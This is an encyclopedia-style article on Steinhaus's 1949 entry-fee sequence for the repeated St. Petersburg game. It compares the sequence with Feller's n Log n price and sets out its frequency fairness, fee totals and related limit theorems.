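# Steinhaus's payment sequence for the repeated St. Petersburg game

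## Why does the St. Petersburg game have no fair price, and what did Feller propose?

Steinhaus's payment sequence is an infinite list of entry fees for a player who repeats the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble with an infinite average prize. The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus proposed the sequence in 1949. It begins 2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16 (in ducats). In probability theory, the fair fee for a gamble is usually its average prize, but for this game that fee would be infinite and nobody could pay it. Steinhaus was responding to the probabilist William Feller, who in 1945 had changed this rule by letting the fee depend on the number of games.

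### The game and its expectation

Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads for the first time. If that happens on toss k, he pays Paul 2^k ducats. Paul therefore wins 2 ducats with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The expectation of a gamble is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is

(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...,

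which grows past every finite number. No single prize is infinite, and most are small. In three games out of four Paul wins no more than 4 ducats, and he wins more than 1,000 in only one game out of 512. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the problem, thought that any halfway sensible man would sell his chance for forty ducats. The clash between that modest sum and the infinite expectation is the St. Petersburg paradox.

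Nicolaus Bernoulli first posed the question in a letter of 9 September 1713, with a die that the player throws until a six comes up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728, and the name comes from the journal of the Petersburg academy, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published his discussion in 1738. The prizes in the eighteenth-century coin game were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Feller doubled them, which makes every term of the expectation 1 instead of 1/2, though the sum is infinite either way. Csörgő and Simons (1993), in *On Steinhaus' resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, double the historical figures to match Feller's, so Bernoulli's "twenty" ducats become forty and Steinhaus's list, 1, 2, 1, 4, ..., becomes 2, 4, 2, 8, ....

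### Why the expectation is usually the fair fee

Suppose Paul throws an ordinary die and receives as many ducats as the number he rolls. His expected prize is 3.5 ducats. He can never win that amount in one throw, but it is the fair fee because, by the law of large numbers, his average prize over many throws is very likely to be close to 3.5. If Peter charges 3 ducats a throw, Paul will probably be ahead by about n/2 ducats after n throws, and if Peter charges 4, Paul will probably be behind by about as much. The difference between total prizes and total fees is small compared with n only when the fee is 3.5.

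This is a weaker sort of fairness than the word suggests, and Feller (1957), in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, complained about the harm the word had done. The law of large numbers limits the size of the gap between prizes and fees, but doesn't determine which player the gap favours. Feller gave an example of a "fair" game in which the player nearly always loses. The player wins 2^k ducats with probability 1/(2^k·k(k+1)), for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and otherwise wins nothing. The expectation is 1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + ... = 1, so the "fair" fee is 1 ducat. Yet as n grows, it becomes practically certain that the player has lost nearly n/Log n ducats or more after n games, where Log is the logarithm to base 2. For a million games, n/Log n is about 50,000 ducats, against fees of a million. The loss keeps growing in ducats but shrinks as a fraction of the fees,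 so it doesn't contradict the law of large numbers.

Feller also assumed that the players agree on the number of games beforehand. The law of large numbers is of little use in predicting the results of a player who may stop whenever he is ahead.

The law of large numbers has two versions. The weak law concerns each number of games separately. For any fixed margin, say one per cent, the chance that the average prize after n games misses the expectation by more than that margin tends to zero as n increases. Mathematicians call this convergence in probability. The strong law concerns an endless series of games. With probability 1, the average eventually stays within the margin for good, which is called convergence with probability 1.

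The weak law can hold without the strong law. Suppose a mishap strikes game n with probability 1/n, independently of the other games. A mishap at game one million is extremely unlikely, but because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite sum, mishaps keep happening forever with probability 1. A weak law can hold despite such mishaps because they become increasingly unlikely at any given game, but a strong law can't because they never stop. When the expectation is finite, both laws hold, so the distinction doesn't matter to someone playing with ordinary dice.

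Because the expectation is infinite, neither law supplies a fee. Feller gave a short argument that no other constant fee for the St. Petersburg game is fair either. Suppose the rules change so that Paul gets nothing if the first N tosses are all tails. The expectation is then N ducats, the sum of N terms each equal to 1. If Peter charges 20 ducats for a game limited to 21 tosses, the expectation is 21, so Paul gains about a ducat per game in the long run. He does at least as well in the unlimited game at the same fee. With a higher limit, the same argument works for a fee of 200 ducats or 2 million, so every constant fee is eventually too low. Classical writers concluded that the fair fee is infinite, but Peter and Paul can't use such a fee, since every actual prize is finite.

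"Eventually" may be a very long time, though. The higher the fee, the more games Paul must play before a profit becomes likely, so Feller thought it meaningless to call the game favourable to Paul without stating the number of games.

### Feller's price for n games

Feller kept the old standard of fairness and gave up the constant fee. Let S(n) be Paul's total winnings in n games and e(n) the total of the fees he pays for them. The fees are fair in the classical sense if the ratio S(n)/e(n) tends to 1 in probability. With a finite expectation μ, the choice e(n) = nμ achieves this, and that is just the weak law again. For the St. Petersburg game Feller proved that

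S(n)/(n Log n) → 1 in probability,

so that e(n) = n Log n does the same job. If Paul plays n games he pays n Log n ducats in all, or Log n per game. For 8 games, Log 8 = 3 and the price is 24 ducats. For 1,024 games, Log 1,024 = 10 and the price is 10,240 ducats. Each doubling of the number of games adds one ducat to the price of every game in the series.

A rough count shows where the logarithm comes from. In 1,024 games Paul can expect about 512 prizes of 2 ducats, 256 of 4 ducats, 128 of 8 ducats, and so on down to a single prize of 1,024 ducats. Each of these ten sizes brings in 1,024 ducats, for a total of 10,240. The count leaves out the one game, on average, that has a larger prize. That game causes the difficulty, because its prize might be 2,048 ducats or 2 million.

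Feller's proof handles such prizes by truncation, treating any prize larger than T = n Log n as zero. He then shows that truncation seldom changes the total and that the truncated total is predictable.

1. *The cut seldom matters.* Let 2^r be the largest prize that does not exceed T. Paul wins more than T only if the first r tosses are all tails, which has probability 1/2^r, and this is less than 2/T. Over n games the chance of even one such prize is therefore less than 2n/T = 2/Log n. This tends to zero.

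2. *The average is about right.* A truncated prize has expectation r, one ducat for each possible size. Since 2^r lies between T/2 and T, r is within 1 of Log T, which equals Log n + Log Log n. The second term grows so slowly that r/Log n tends to 1, and the truncated total has a mean close to n Log n.

3. *The spread is small in proportion.* The expected square of a truncated prize is 2 + 4 + ... + 2^r, which is less than 2T. The variance of the total (its average squared distance from the mean) is then below 2nT = 2n² Log n. The square of the mean is at least n²(Log n)² once n reaches 4. Dividing one by the other gives a relative variance of at most 2/Log n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the total misses its mean by more than a fraction ε is at most 2/(ε² Log n), which also tends to zero.

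The cut at n Log n is a compromise. With a cut at n, the leftover game from the rough count would remain, because about one prize per series exceeds n however long the series is. A cut at n² would include prizes so large that the bound on the relative variance would grow without limit.

The bounds in this argument shrink slowly, like 1/Log n. With 1,024 games, step 1 only guarantees that the chance of a prize above the cut is below 1/5 (a direct count gives 1/8), and the truncated mean is 13 ducats per game, while the price is 10. To push the bound 2/Log n below one per cent, Paul would have to play more than 2^200 games, a number with 61 digits. These are upper bounds from one proof, and the true probabilities may be lower, but the theorem should not be read as a guarantee about an evening's play.

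The theorem gives an estimate of how long a constant fee protects Peter. Winnings average roughly Log n ducats per game over n games, so they reach a constant fee of c ducats when n is around 2^c. That takes about a million games at 20 ducats a game and about a trillion at Bernoulli's 40. Refusing to pay 40 ducats therefore seems quite reasonable, at least for anyone who expects to play fewer than a trillion games.

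### A block of games or a rising fee

"Log n per game" can describe two arrangements. In the first, Peter and Paul agree on n games in advance and every game costs Log n. If they agree on 1,024 games, Paul pays 10 ducats for each. In the second, they set no number in advance and the fee rises as they play, with the kth game costing Log k. Paul then pays nothing for the first game, 1 ducat for the second, 2 for the fourth and 3 for the eighth. Steinhaus described Feller's solution as a variable fee for the nth repetition of the game, which sounds like the second arrangement. Csörgő and Simons take that fee to be Feller's average price, Log n per game, which fits the first.

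The two arrangements cost different amounts. Under the rising fee Paul's total after n games is

Log 1 + Log 2 + ... + Log n = Log(n!),

and Stirling's approximation for factorials puts this at about n Log n − 1.44n, where 1.44 is the logarithm of e to base 2.

| Games | Log n for every game | Log k for the kth game | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | about 15.3 | 36% |
| 1,024 | 10,240 | about 8,769 | 14% |
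| 1,048,576 | about 20.97 million | about 19.46 million | 7% |

The shortfall is about 1.44 ducats per game however long the series is, while the price per game grows without limit, so the ratio of the two totals tends to 1 and both arrangements are fair by Feller's standard. To keep the running total at n Log n with a rising fee, Peter has to charge about Log k + 1.44 for the kth game, because each new game also raises the average price of the earlier ones.

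The standard is loose enough that both totals pass. Peter could add 5 or even 50 ducats to the price of every game, and the ratio of winnings to fees would still tend to 1 in probability. Feller's theorem fixes only the leading term of the price, but a few ducats per game may well decide who ends up ahead. *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* (2013) points out that the theorem does not determine whether S(n) − n Log n is more likely to be positive or negative.

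The arrangement also affects which guarantee Paul might want. If he plays a block of n games, a weak law is the natural one, since only the final total counts. If he pays as he goes and never has to stop, he might reasonably want a strong law, but Gut (2010), in *Limit theorems for a generalized St Petersburg game*, explains why there is none for this game.

The formula also fails to price a single game. For n = 1 it gives a price of Log 1 = 0, although the game always pays at least 2 ducats. Two games cost 2 ducats and pay at least 4. Four games cost 8 ducats, which is the least Paul can win, so he cannot lose money until he plays a fifth. Steinhaus accepted this limitation, holding that a price should be set for a sequence of games and not for an individual one. He then looked for a different way to price the sequence.

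## How is Steinhaus's sequence built, and in what sense is it fair?

Steinhaus (1949), in *The so-called Petersburg paradox*, kept Feller's idea of pricing a sequence of games but changed the standard of fairness. Feller wanted the total fees to keep pace with the total winnings, whereas Steinhaus wanted each amount to appear as often among the fees as among the prizes in the long run.

The note is three pages long, and for decades hardly anyone seems to have noticed it. Feller reviewed it for *Mathematical Reviews* in 1951 but did not mention it in the later editions of his textbook, and the volume of Steinhaus's selected papers published in Warsaw in 1985 omits it. Csörgő and Simons had already compiled a bibliography of more than 340 entries on the St. Petersburg problem when a last search turned up Feller's review. Two colleagues then got them a copy of the note from Poland. The quotations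 from the note here come from Csörgő and Simons's 1993 paper, which smooths Steinhaus's English a little, doubles his amounts and changes his pennies to ducats.

### Filling in the blanks

Steinhaus starts with a row of blanks, one for each game, and writes a 2 in every other blank, beginning with the first. He then puts a 4 in every second blank that is left, an 8 in every second blank left after that, and so on. For the first eight games the passes look like this:

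| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the twos | 2 | | 2 | | 2 | | 2 | |
| After the fours | 2 | 4 | 2 | | 2 | 4 | 2 | |
| After the eights | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | |
| After the sixteens | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

Every pass fills the first blank that remains, so each game gets a fee sooner or later. The twos go to games 1, 3, 5, ..., the fours to games 2, 6, 10, ..., and the eights to games 4, 12, 20, .... In general, the fee 2^k falls at the positions

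2^(k−1) + m·2^k, for m = 0, 1, 2, ....

Peter charges 2^k ducats for each game whose number is divisible by 2^(k−1) but not by 2^k. The fee for game n is therefore twice the highest power of 2 that divides n, and he can work it out without writing down the earlier fees. For game 1,000, which is 8 × 125, he charges 16 ducats. For game 1,001 he charges 2, and for game 1,024 he charges 2,048.

The entry *Highest power of 2 dividing n* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences includes another way to build the sequence, contributed by Benoit Cloitre. With the entry's terms doubled to give Steinhaus's fees, the construction starts with a single 2. Each step joins two copies of the list and doubles the last term. This gives 2, 4, then 2, 4, 2, 8, then 2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16. Each new largest fee comes at the end of a list whose length is a power of 2.

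The position rule also gives the number of times each fee has occurred. The fee 2^k appears among the first n fees once for every m with 2^(k−1) + m·2^k ≤ n, which is the same as m + 1 ≤ n/2^k + 1/2. The number of such m is

⌊n/2^k + 1/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. In other words, the count is n/2^k rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves going up. Among the first 1,000 fees there are 500 twos, 250 fours, 125 eights, 63 sixteens, 31 thirty-twos and so on, down to one fee of 1,024. Rounding changes a number by at most 1/2, so the share of 2^k among the first n fees differs from 1/2^k by at most 1/(2n). As n grows the share tends to 1/2^k, which is exactly the probability that Paul wins 2^k ducats in a game.

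### Which strong law?

The fees are a fixed list and the prizes are random, so Steinhaus needed a theorem to connect them. He described his solution as "based on a sort of strong law of large numbers", in contrast to the weak law behind Feller's price. He claimed that, with probability 1, Paul's prizes in an endless series of games have the same limiting distribution as the fees. He wrote that this justifies "calling the game fair in a new sense of the word".

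Chow and Robbins showed in 1961 that Feller's theorem has no strong form. Csörgő and Simons found no evidence that Steinhaus had anticipated this, and they concluded that the strong law he mentioned was instead a law about frequencies.

Steinhaus's other publication of the same year, *Różne formy prawa wielkich liczb* ("Various forms of the law of large numbers") (Steinhaus 1949), supports these points. This short survey for a Czech journal lists the strong law for averages as law II and a separate statement as law III. Under law III, if random quantities are independent in pairs and share a distribution, then with probability 1 the observed values have that same distribution, meaning that the share of values below any given level tends to the probability of a value below it. Steinhaus based the proof on a theorem of Cantelli and pointed out that it does not assume a finite expectation. He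 then derived the solution of the Petersburg paradox from law III, using the original, undoubled fees.

The share of games in which Paul wins a given prize converges even though the game's expectation is infinite. We can score each game 1 if Paul wins exactly 8 ducats and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 1/8, which is finite, so the ordinary strong law applies to the scores. Their average is the share of games in which Paul has won 8 ducats, and it tends to 1/8 with probability 1. The same argument works for each of the other prizes. Because there are only countably many prizes, the exceptional cases, each with probability 0, together still have probability 0, so all the shares converge simultaneously with probability 1.

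A prize of 2 million ducats would greatly increase the total winnings of a thousand games, but it changes the frequencies no more than a prize of 2 ducats does, because each is one game in a thousand. Steinhaus got a law that holds with probability 1 by counting prizes and ignoring how large they are.

Law III concerns only how often the amounts occur, not their order. In the same survey, Steinhaus called a sequence of numbers random only if it is independent of its own shifted copies, and his fees fail that test. The fee is never 2 ducats twice in a row, but Paul wins 2 ducats in both of two successive games a quarter of the time. Paul also knows in advance when each large fee is due, although he can't predict any of the large prizes.

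### How close is the match?

For eight games, the fees compare with the true probabilities as follows.

| Amount in ducats | Number among the first 8 fees | Share of the fees | Probability as a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| More than 16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |

The first three rows agree exactly. The single fee of 16 has to cover all prizes of 16 or more. Paul's actual prizes are much less regular. The chance that eight games bring him exactly four 2s, two 4s, one 8 and one 16, in any order, is about 1 in 39.

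Csörgő and Simons measured the match for other values of n by comparing distribution functions. The game's distribution function, F(x), is the probability that Paul wins x ducats or less, and F_n(x) is the share of the first n fees that are x ducats or less. They proved that the largest gap between F_n(x) and F(x), over all x, is at least 1/(2n) and less than 1/n.

The argument is short. A fee is larger than 2^k exactly when 2^k divides the number of the game, so the first n fees include ⌊n/2^k⌋ such fees. Their share is ⌊n/2^k⌋/n, while the probability of a prize above 2^k is 1/2^k. The difference between the two is

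(n/2^k − ⌊n/2^k⌋)/n,

and the bracket holds the fractional part of n/2^k, which is never negative and always less than 1. Both distribution functions change only at powers of 2, so there is nothing else to check, and the gap is below 1/n. For the lower bound, let 2^k be the first power of 2 greater than n. Then n/2^k lies between 1/2 and 1, its fractional part is at least 1/2, and the gap is at least 1/(2n).

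When n is a power of 2, the gap is exactly 1/(2n), which is 1/16 for eight games. After seven games, before Peter has charged the fee of 16, the gap is 1/8. Csörgő and Simons also showed that doubling the number of games halves the gap, so it is 1/16 after fourteen games.

This is close to the best possible. The share of n fees above any given amount is a multiple of 1/n. For every n, some power of 2 makes n/2^k at least 1/4 and less than 1/2, so the true probability 1/2^k of a payoff above 2^k differs from every multiple of 1/n by at least 1/(4n). Any list of n fees therefore misses F by at least 1/(4n) somewhere.

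Random prizes match F much less closely. By the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, the general form of the frequency law that Steinhaus used, the largest gap between observed frequencies and true probabilities tends to 0 with probability 1. Bartl and Mendelson (2023) state in *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* that after n observations this gap is at most √Δ with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−2Δn), for any positive Δ. They also quote a lower bound of the same form, which holds unless the random quantity takes a single value nearly all the time. Together, the bounds imply that the typical gap is a constant multiple of 1/√n.

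For 1,024 games, the first bound puts the gap for Paul's prizes below 0.043 with at least 95 per cent probability. The gap for the fees is 1/2,048, or about 0.0005. Paul has to play four times as many games to halve the typical gap for the prizes.

Nearly all of the mismatch between fees and prizes therefore comes from Paul's luck. In 1,024 games he pays 2 ducats exactly 512 times, but the number of times he wins 2 ducats has a standard deviation of 16, so a difference of 10 or 20 games is ordinary. Over a million games the standard deviation is 500. As more games are played, the difference in the counts tends to grow while the difference in the shares shrinks, much as with the losses in Feller's "fair" game. Steinhaus promised equal proportions in the long run, which doesn't require Paul to get each fee back as a prize.

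### The Steinhaus game

Csörgő and Simons looked at the remaining difference from Paul's side. Instead of the St. Petersburg game, Peter could offer to pick one of the first n fees at random, with equal probability, and pay Paul that amount. They call this a Steinhaus game. With n = 8, Paul wins 2 ducats with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and 8 or 16 with probability 1/8 each. His expected prize is 5 ducats.

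The real game has an infinite expectation, so by the usual rule Paul should prefer it. Someone who distrusts infinite expectations can reach the same conclusion by comparing probabilities. The chance of winning more than 2^k ducats is ⌊n/2^k⌋/n in the Steinhaus game and 1/2^k in the real one. The first chance is never larger than the second, and it is zero for large enough k. The real game therefore gives Paul at least as good a chance of winning more than any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. In probability theory, the real game is said to stochastically dominate the Steinhaus game. Paul should then prefer the real game if he prefers more money to less, however cautious he is about risk.

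When n is a power of 2, the Steinhaus game is the St. Petersburg game with the prize capped at 2n ducats. In the table for eight games, adding the probabilities of all prizes above 16 to the probability of 16 turns the last column into the column of shares. Similarly, the first 1,024 fees correspond to a game in which Peter pays at most 2,048 ducats.

Among the first n fees, the share above a given power of 2 never exceeds the probability of a prize above that power, and prizes larger than the largest fee among them are always left out. By Csörgő and Simons's measure this omission is tiny, less than 1/n, but the omitted prizes contribute an infinite amount to the expected prize.

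### Frequencies without amounts

When Paul wins the number of ducats he rolls on a die, Steinhaus's standard gives the classical fee of 3.5 ducats on average. Peter can charge 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and then start again from 1, so that each fee comes up in one game out of six, as each prize does in the long run. If the fees and prizes stay below some fixed limit, equal frequencies imply equal averages.

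Without such a limit, matching frequencies are not enough to make the totals balance. Suppose that Peter changes Steinhaus's list at games 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, charging the square of the game's number for each. This affects 11 of the first 1,024 games and 21 of the first 1,048,576. The share of altered fees tends to zero, so the limiting frequencies stay the same and the new list is as fair as the old one in Steinhaus's sense. Yet Paul would have to pay 1,048,576 ducats for game 1,024 alone, about a hundred times Feller's price for all 1,024 games. Peter could also waive the fees for the altered games without changing the limiting frequencies. To find out whether Steinhaus's own fees make the totals balance, one has to add them up.

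## Do the payments balance the winnings?

Squaring a few fees is a crude way to upset the totals. Gentler changes upset them too, as two elementary checks show.

In the first, Peter follows Steinhaus's list but never charges more than Log n ducats for game n. This limit reaches 8 ducats at game 256. After that, Peter charges 8 ducats exactly where Steinhaus does. The first 256 games do not affect long-run frequencies, so 8 keeps its frequency of 1/8, and the other amounts keep theirs for the same reason. But the total is much lower. In the first 1,048,576 games, no fee is above 20 ducats and Paul pays at most 5.25 ducats a game on average, while Feller's price is 20. In general, the average fee over n games is at most Log Log n + 1, which becomes negligible compared with Log n.

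In the second check, Peter squares every prize and every fee. He pays 4^k ducats if the first head comes on toss k, and he charges 4^k ducats wherever Steinhaus's list has 2^k. The frequencies match as well as before, since only the labels have changed. Over 1,024 games Paul pays 6,289,408 ducats, two-thirds of it for the last game. His winnings are far less predictable:

- With probability 0.22 he wins at least one prize of 4^13 ducats (about 67 million) or more, over ten times all his fees.
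- With probability 0.37 he wins no prize above 4^10 ducats, and in that case his total averages about 2.1 million, a third of his fees.

These probabilities hardly change no matter how many times the number of games doubles. In *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited*, Gut and Martin-Löf (2015) prove a theorem for a wider family of games that includes this one. For this game, it implies that the total winnings after 2^m games, divided by 4^m, tend to a random quantity rather than a fixed number. Therefore, no list of fees fixed in advance, including Steinhaus's, can balance the totals in this game.

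The original game is more manageable because each size of prize adds about the same amount to the total winnings. As the number of games grows, the many small and medium prizes, whose total is predictable, eventually outweigh the few largest ones.

### Adding up the fees

The sum is easiest to compute when the number of games is a power of 2. Among the first 2^r fees, the twos add up to 2^r ducats, and so do the fours, the eights and each larger amount up to 2^r, for a total of r·2^r ducats. The last fee is 2^(r+1), so the 2^r games cost (r + 2)·2^r ducats in all.

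After game 2^r the list starts again, so game 2^r + j costs the same as game j for any j below 2^r. Any series therefore splits into blocks whose lengths are powers of 2. A hundred games, for instance, are 64 + 32 + 4, and they cost

8·64 + 7·32 + 4·4 = 752 ducats.

Csörgő and Simons stated the rule in terms of binary digits. If n is the sum of a_r·2^r, where each a_r is 0 or 1, then

s(n) = Σ (r + 2)·a_r·2^r.

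Doubling n moves every binary digit up one place, which adds 1 to each multiplier (r + 2). The average fee s(n)/n therefore rises by exactly 1 ducat when the number of games doubles, and so does Log n. The difference between them stays the same, so it can depend only on where n lies between two powers of 2. Csörgő and Simons wrote this as

s(n)/n = Log n + ξ(γ),

where γ is n divided by the smallest power of 2 that is not below n. If γ has the binary digits ε₁, ε₂, ... after the point, then

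ξ(γ) = 2 − Log γ − (1/γ)·Σ k·ε_k/2^k.

For n = 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, γ is 3/4 and ξ is about 1.08. It has been proved that ξ is always greater than 0 and at most 2, and that it equals 2 only when n is a power of 2. Steinhaus's fees therefore cost Paul more than Feller's price for every number of games, but by at most 2 ducats a game.

The excess over Feller's price depends heavily on when the series ends. For 1,023 games the binary digits are ten ones, and the formula gives 10,240 ducats, about 11 more than Feller's price. Game 1,024 costs 2,048 ducats and brings the total to 12,288, while Feller's price for 1,024 games is 10,240. This one game raises ξ from about 0.01 to 2. *Three hundred years of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Huang, 2013) notes that a player who knows the list could stop just before such a fee.

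Between one power of 2 and the next, ξ falls from 2 almost to 0, but jumps up at each large fee. At game 768, for example, Peter charges 512 ducats, which raises the average fee by about two-thirds of a ducat.

None of this disturbs the balance in Feller's sense. The ratio of s(n) to n Log n is 1 + ξ/Log n, so it lies between 1 and 1 + 2/Log n, and it tends to 1. Feller's theorem gives the same limit for S(n)/(n Log n), in probability. Dividing one by the other,

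S(n)/s(n) → 1 in probability.

The totals do balance, although matching frequencies alone could not have ensured it. The capped list fails because its large fees come too late. In Steinhaus's list, the largest of the first n fees is always more than n ducats and at most 2n, which is about the size of the largest prize Paul can expect. However, the percentage by which Steinhaus's total exceeds Feller's price falls slowly, from 20 per cent after 1,024 games to 10 per cent after 1,048,576.

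### Who is likely to be ahead?

Balance in this sense does not determine which player is more likely to have made money. Csörgő and Simons computed the exact probabilities for series of up to 32 games. The table gives some of these probabilities, with ties counted as wins for Peter and Feller's prices rounded down to whole ducats.

| Games | Feller's price | Steinhaus's total | Peter's chance at Feller's price | Peter's chance at Steinhaus's total |
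|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 40 | 0.126 | 0.457 |
| 16 | 64 | 96 | 0.160 | 0.449 |
| 24 | 110 | 136 | 0.172 | 0.331 |
| 31 | 153 | 160 | 0.171 | 0.208 |
| 32 | 160 | 224 | 0.179 | 0.447 |

At Feller's price, Peter loses the series more than four times out of five. Steinhaus's fees improve his chances, but how much depends on the number of games. After 31 games, his chance of not losing is hardly better than at Feller's price, but the 64-ducat fee for game 32 more than doubles it.

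Longer series give similar results. As n grows, Peter's chance at Feller's price settles between 0.2070 and 0.2073. Under Steinhaus's fees, it keeps varying, from about 0.207 when n is just below a power of 2 to 0.442 when n is a power of 2. To give Peter an even chance, Paul would have to pay between 2.58 and 2.61 ducats a game more than Log n, but Steinhaus's fees average at most 2 ducats more. For 1,024 games, the even-chance price is about 12,900 ducats in total, roughly 600 more than Steinhaus's fees.

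An even chance may not satisfy Peter either, because his possible losses are unlimited, while his gains are limited by the 2 ducats or more that Paul wins in every game. Csörgő and Simons (2006), in *Pooling strategies for St Petersburg gamblers*, suggested that the players first agree on a probability above 1/2 that Peter will win the series, and then set the price to match. Huang describes an approximation by the Swedish mathematician Anders Martin-Löf, under which Peter would have to charge about 2,048 ducats a game above Log n to reduce his chance of a loss to roughly one in a thousand.

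### Why the gap grows with the number of games

In the note that Csörgő and Simons quote, Steinhaus described Feller's principle as requiring that a player's net gain be "small in comparison with n". A die game with a fee of 3.5 ducats meets this requirement, but no fixed list of fees can meet it in the St. Petersburg game. Feller's theorem shows only that the net gain is small in comparison with n Log n. The net gain remains of the same order as n.

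Martin-Löf proved the result behind this in 1985. As n runs through the powers of 2, the distribution of S(n)/n − Log n, the number of ducats per game by which Paul's winnings exceed Feller's price, tends to a limit. This limiting distribution is spread over the whole number line, whereas it would be concentrated at 0 if the net gain were small in comparison with n. The limiting excess is negative with probability about 0.207, has a median of 2.6, and takes large positive values often enough that it has no finite mean. Changing the fees shifts this distribution but cannot make it narrower.

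The limiting distribution along the sequence 3, 6, 12, 24, ... differs from the one for powers of 2. Csörgő and Dodunekova showed in 1991 that a sequence of growing values of n gives a limiting distribution exactly when the position of n between neighbouring powers of 2 converges, counting the two ends of the interval as the same position. There are therefore infinitely many limiting distributions, but none for n running through all the whole numbers.

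Csörgő later proved that for large n the actual distribution is always close to the limiting one for n's position between consecutive powers of 2. As n goes from one power of 2 to the next, the distribution changes gradually and returns to where it began. *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Berkes, 2016) compares this movement to a circular path. Steinhaus's ξ follows a cycle of the same length. Paul's average winnings are about Log n plus a random amount whose distribution depends on n's position, and his average fee is exactly Log n plus ξ. Log n cancels when the average fee is subtracted from the average winnings, and the imbalance is n times the difference.

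Berkes also found that the French probabilist Paul Lévy had stated and essentially proved a theorem of this kind in a remark in a 1935 paper, fifty years before Martin-Löf. Lévy did not mention the St. Petersburg game in that paper, although he had discussed it at length in an earlier book.

Most of the randomness comes from the largest prize. Fukker, Györfi and Kevei (2013), in *Asymptotic behavior of the generalized St. Petersburg sum conditioned on its maximum*, split the possible outcomes according to its size and found the distribution of the total in each case. Their formula for the largest prize gives the following approximate probabilities for 1,024 games:

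| Largest prize in ducats | Probability |
|---|---|
| 512 or less | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 0.23 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 0.17 |
| 8,192 or more | 0.22 |

Steinhaus's largest fee in these games is 2,048 ducats. Paul's largest prize has about a 25% chance of equaling that fee and a 39% chance of exceeding it. A prize of 4,096 ducats adds 4 ducats per game to his average winnings, and one of 8,192 adds 8. If Paul plays twice as many games, the likely sizes of his largest prize also double, so its contribution per game doesn't shrink. With an ordinary die, no single throw can noticeably change the average after a few thousand throws.

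### Why there is no balance with probability 1

If Paul plays on without end, the occasional enormous prize also rules out a strong law. Gut gives a short proof of this result of Chow and Robbins. For any x of at least 2, the chance of a prize above x is at least 1/x. Choose a multiple c, as large as you like. The chance that game n alone pays more than c·n·Log n ducats is then at least

1/(c·n·Log n).

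The sum of these chances over all n is infinite, and the games are independent, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma such prizes occur infinitely often with probability 1. From game 4 on, Steinhaus's total fees are at most twice n Log n, so the same argument applies to them. With probability 1, there will therefore be infinitely many games in which Paul wins at least a thousand times everything he has paid so far.

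However, the sum grows extremely slowly. Suppose Paul has played 1,024 games and is waiting for a single prize worth ten times all his fees to date. A direct estimate shows that he would have to play more than 2^13,000 games before the expected number of such prizes reached one. The strong law fails only over endless play, so nobody could observe the failure at a gaming table.

Gut reports that the lower limit of S(n)/(n Log n), where S(n) is Paul's total winnings after n games, is 1 with probability 1. If Paul keeps playing, his winnings eventually stop falling more than one per cent below his total payments, but the ratio of winnings to payments exceeds every bound infinitely often. The largest prize is responsible for these high ratios. Csörgő and Simons proved in 2007 that if Peter withholds the largest prize won so far, the ratio of the remaining winnings to n Log n tends to 1 with probability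 1.

*The dimension of the St. Petersburg game*, by Kern and Wedrich, treats the sequence as a possible record of Paul's winnings. It is a highly untypical record, because its total divided by n Log n tends to 1, which has probability 0 for real winnings. It is typical, however, in the roughness of the graph of ξ, which is jagged at every scale. Kern and Wedrich measured this roughness by the Hausdorff dimension, a version of dimension that can be fractional for very irregular sets. They found that the graph has dimension 1, and that the corresponding graph of random winnings has the same dimension with probability 1.

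## Does the sequence tell anyone what to pay when expected value is infinite?

Steinhaus's sequence doesn't help someone who decides by expected value. Before any round, the fee is known and finite and the expected prize is infinite, so Paul's expected net gain is infinite and he should play. This is true of game 1, at 2 ducats, and of game 1,048,576, where the fee is 2,097,152 ducats and his chance of winning at least that much is one in 1,048,576. It would still be true if Peter doubled or squared every fee. It is also true if Paul commits to many rounds in advance, since the total of the fees is still finite.

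Some philosophers accept this verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an argument by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that the game is worth any finite fee. They compare the full game with shortened versions whose values rise without limit, as Feller does in his case against constant fees. But Paul also knows that his prize will be finite, and it seems irrational to pay more for something than one will receive. Another problem is that if the game is worth any finite fee, Paul should hand back his whole prize afterward, whether 8 ducats or 8 million, for another try.

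### The average man

Steinhaus ended his note with a different account of how people judge the game. He wrote that the average man, asked for a constant fee, usually names less than 20 ducats. The man counts at most the first 20 terms of the expectation, worth 1 ducat each, because the chance that the game goes past toss 20 is less than one in a million. He doesn't believe this will happen, and a larger prize hardly changes his mind. Yet the same man would probably agree to repeat the game indefinitely at the listed fees, because he would realize that he "pays large fees very rarely", just as rarely as he wins such amounts.

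Steinhaus cited no survey for either claim, but the first has a long history. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed that people should ignore any probability below 1/10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 dies within a day. Under that rule, only the first 13 terms of the expectation count, and they add up to 13 ducats.

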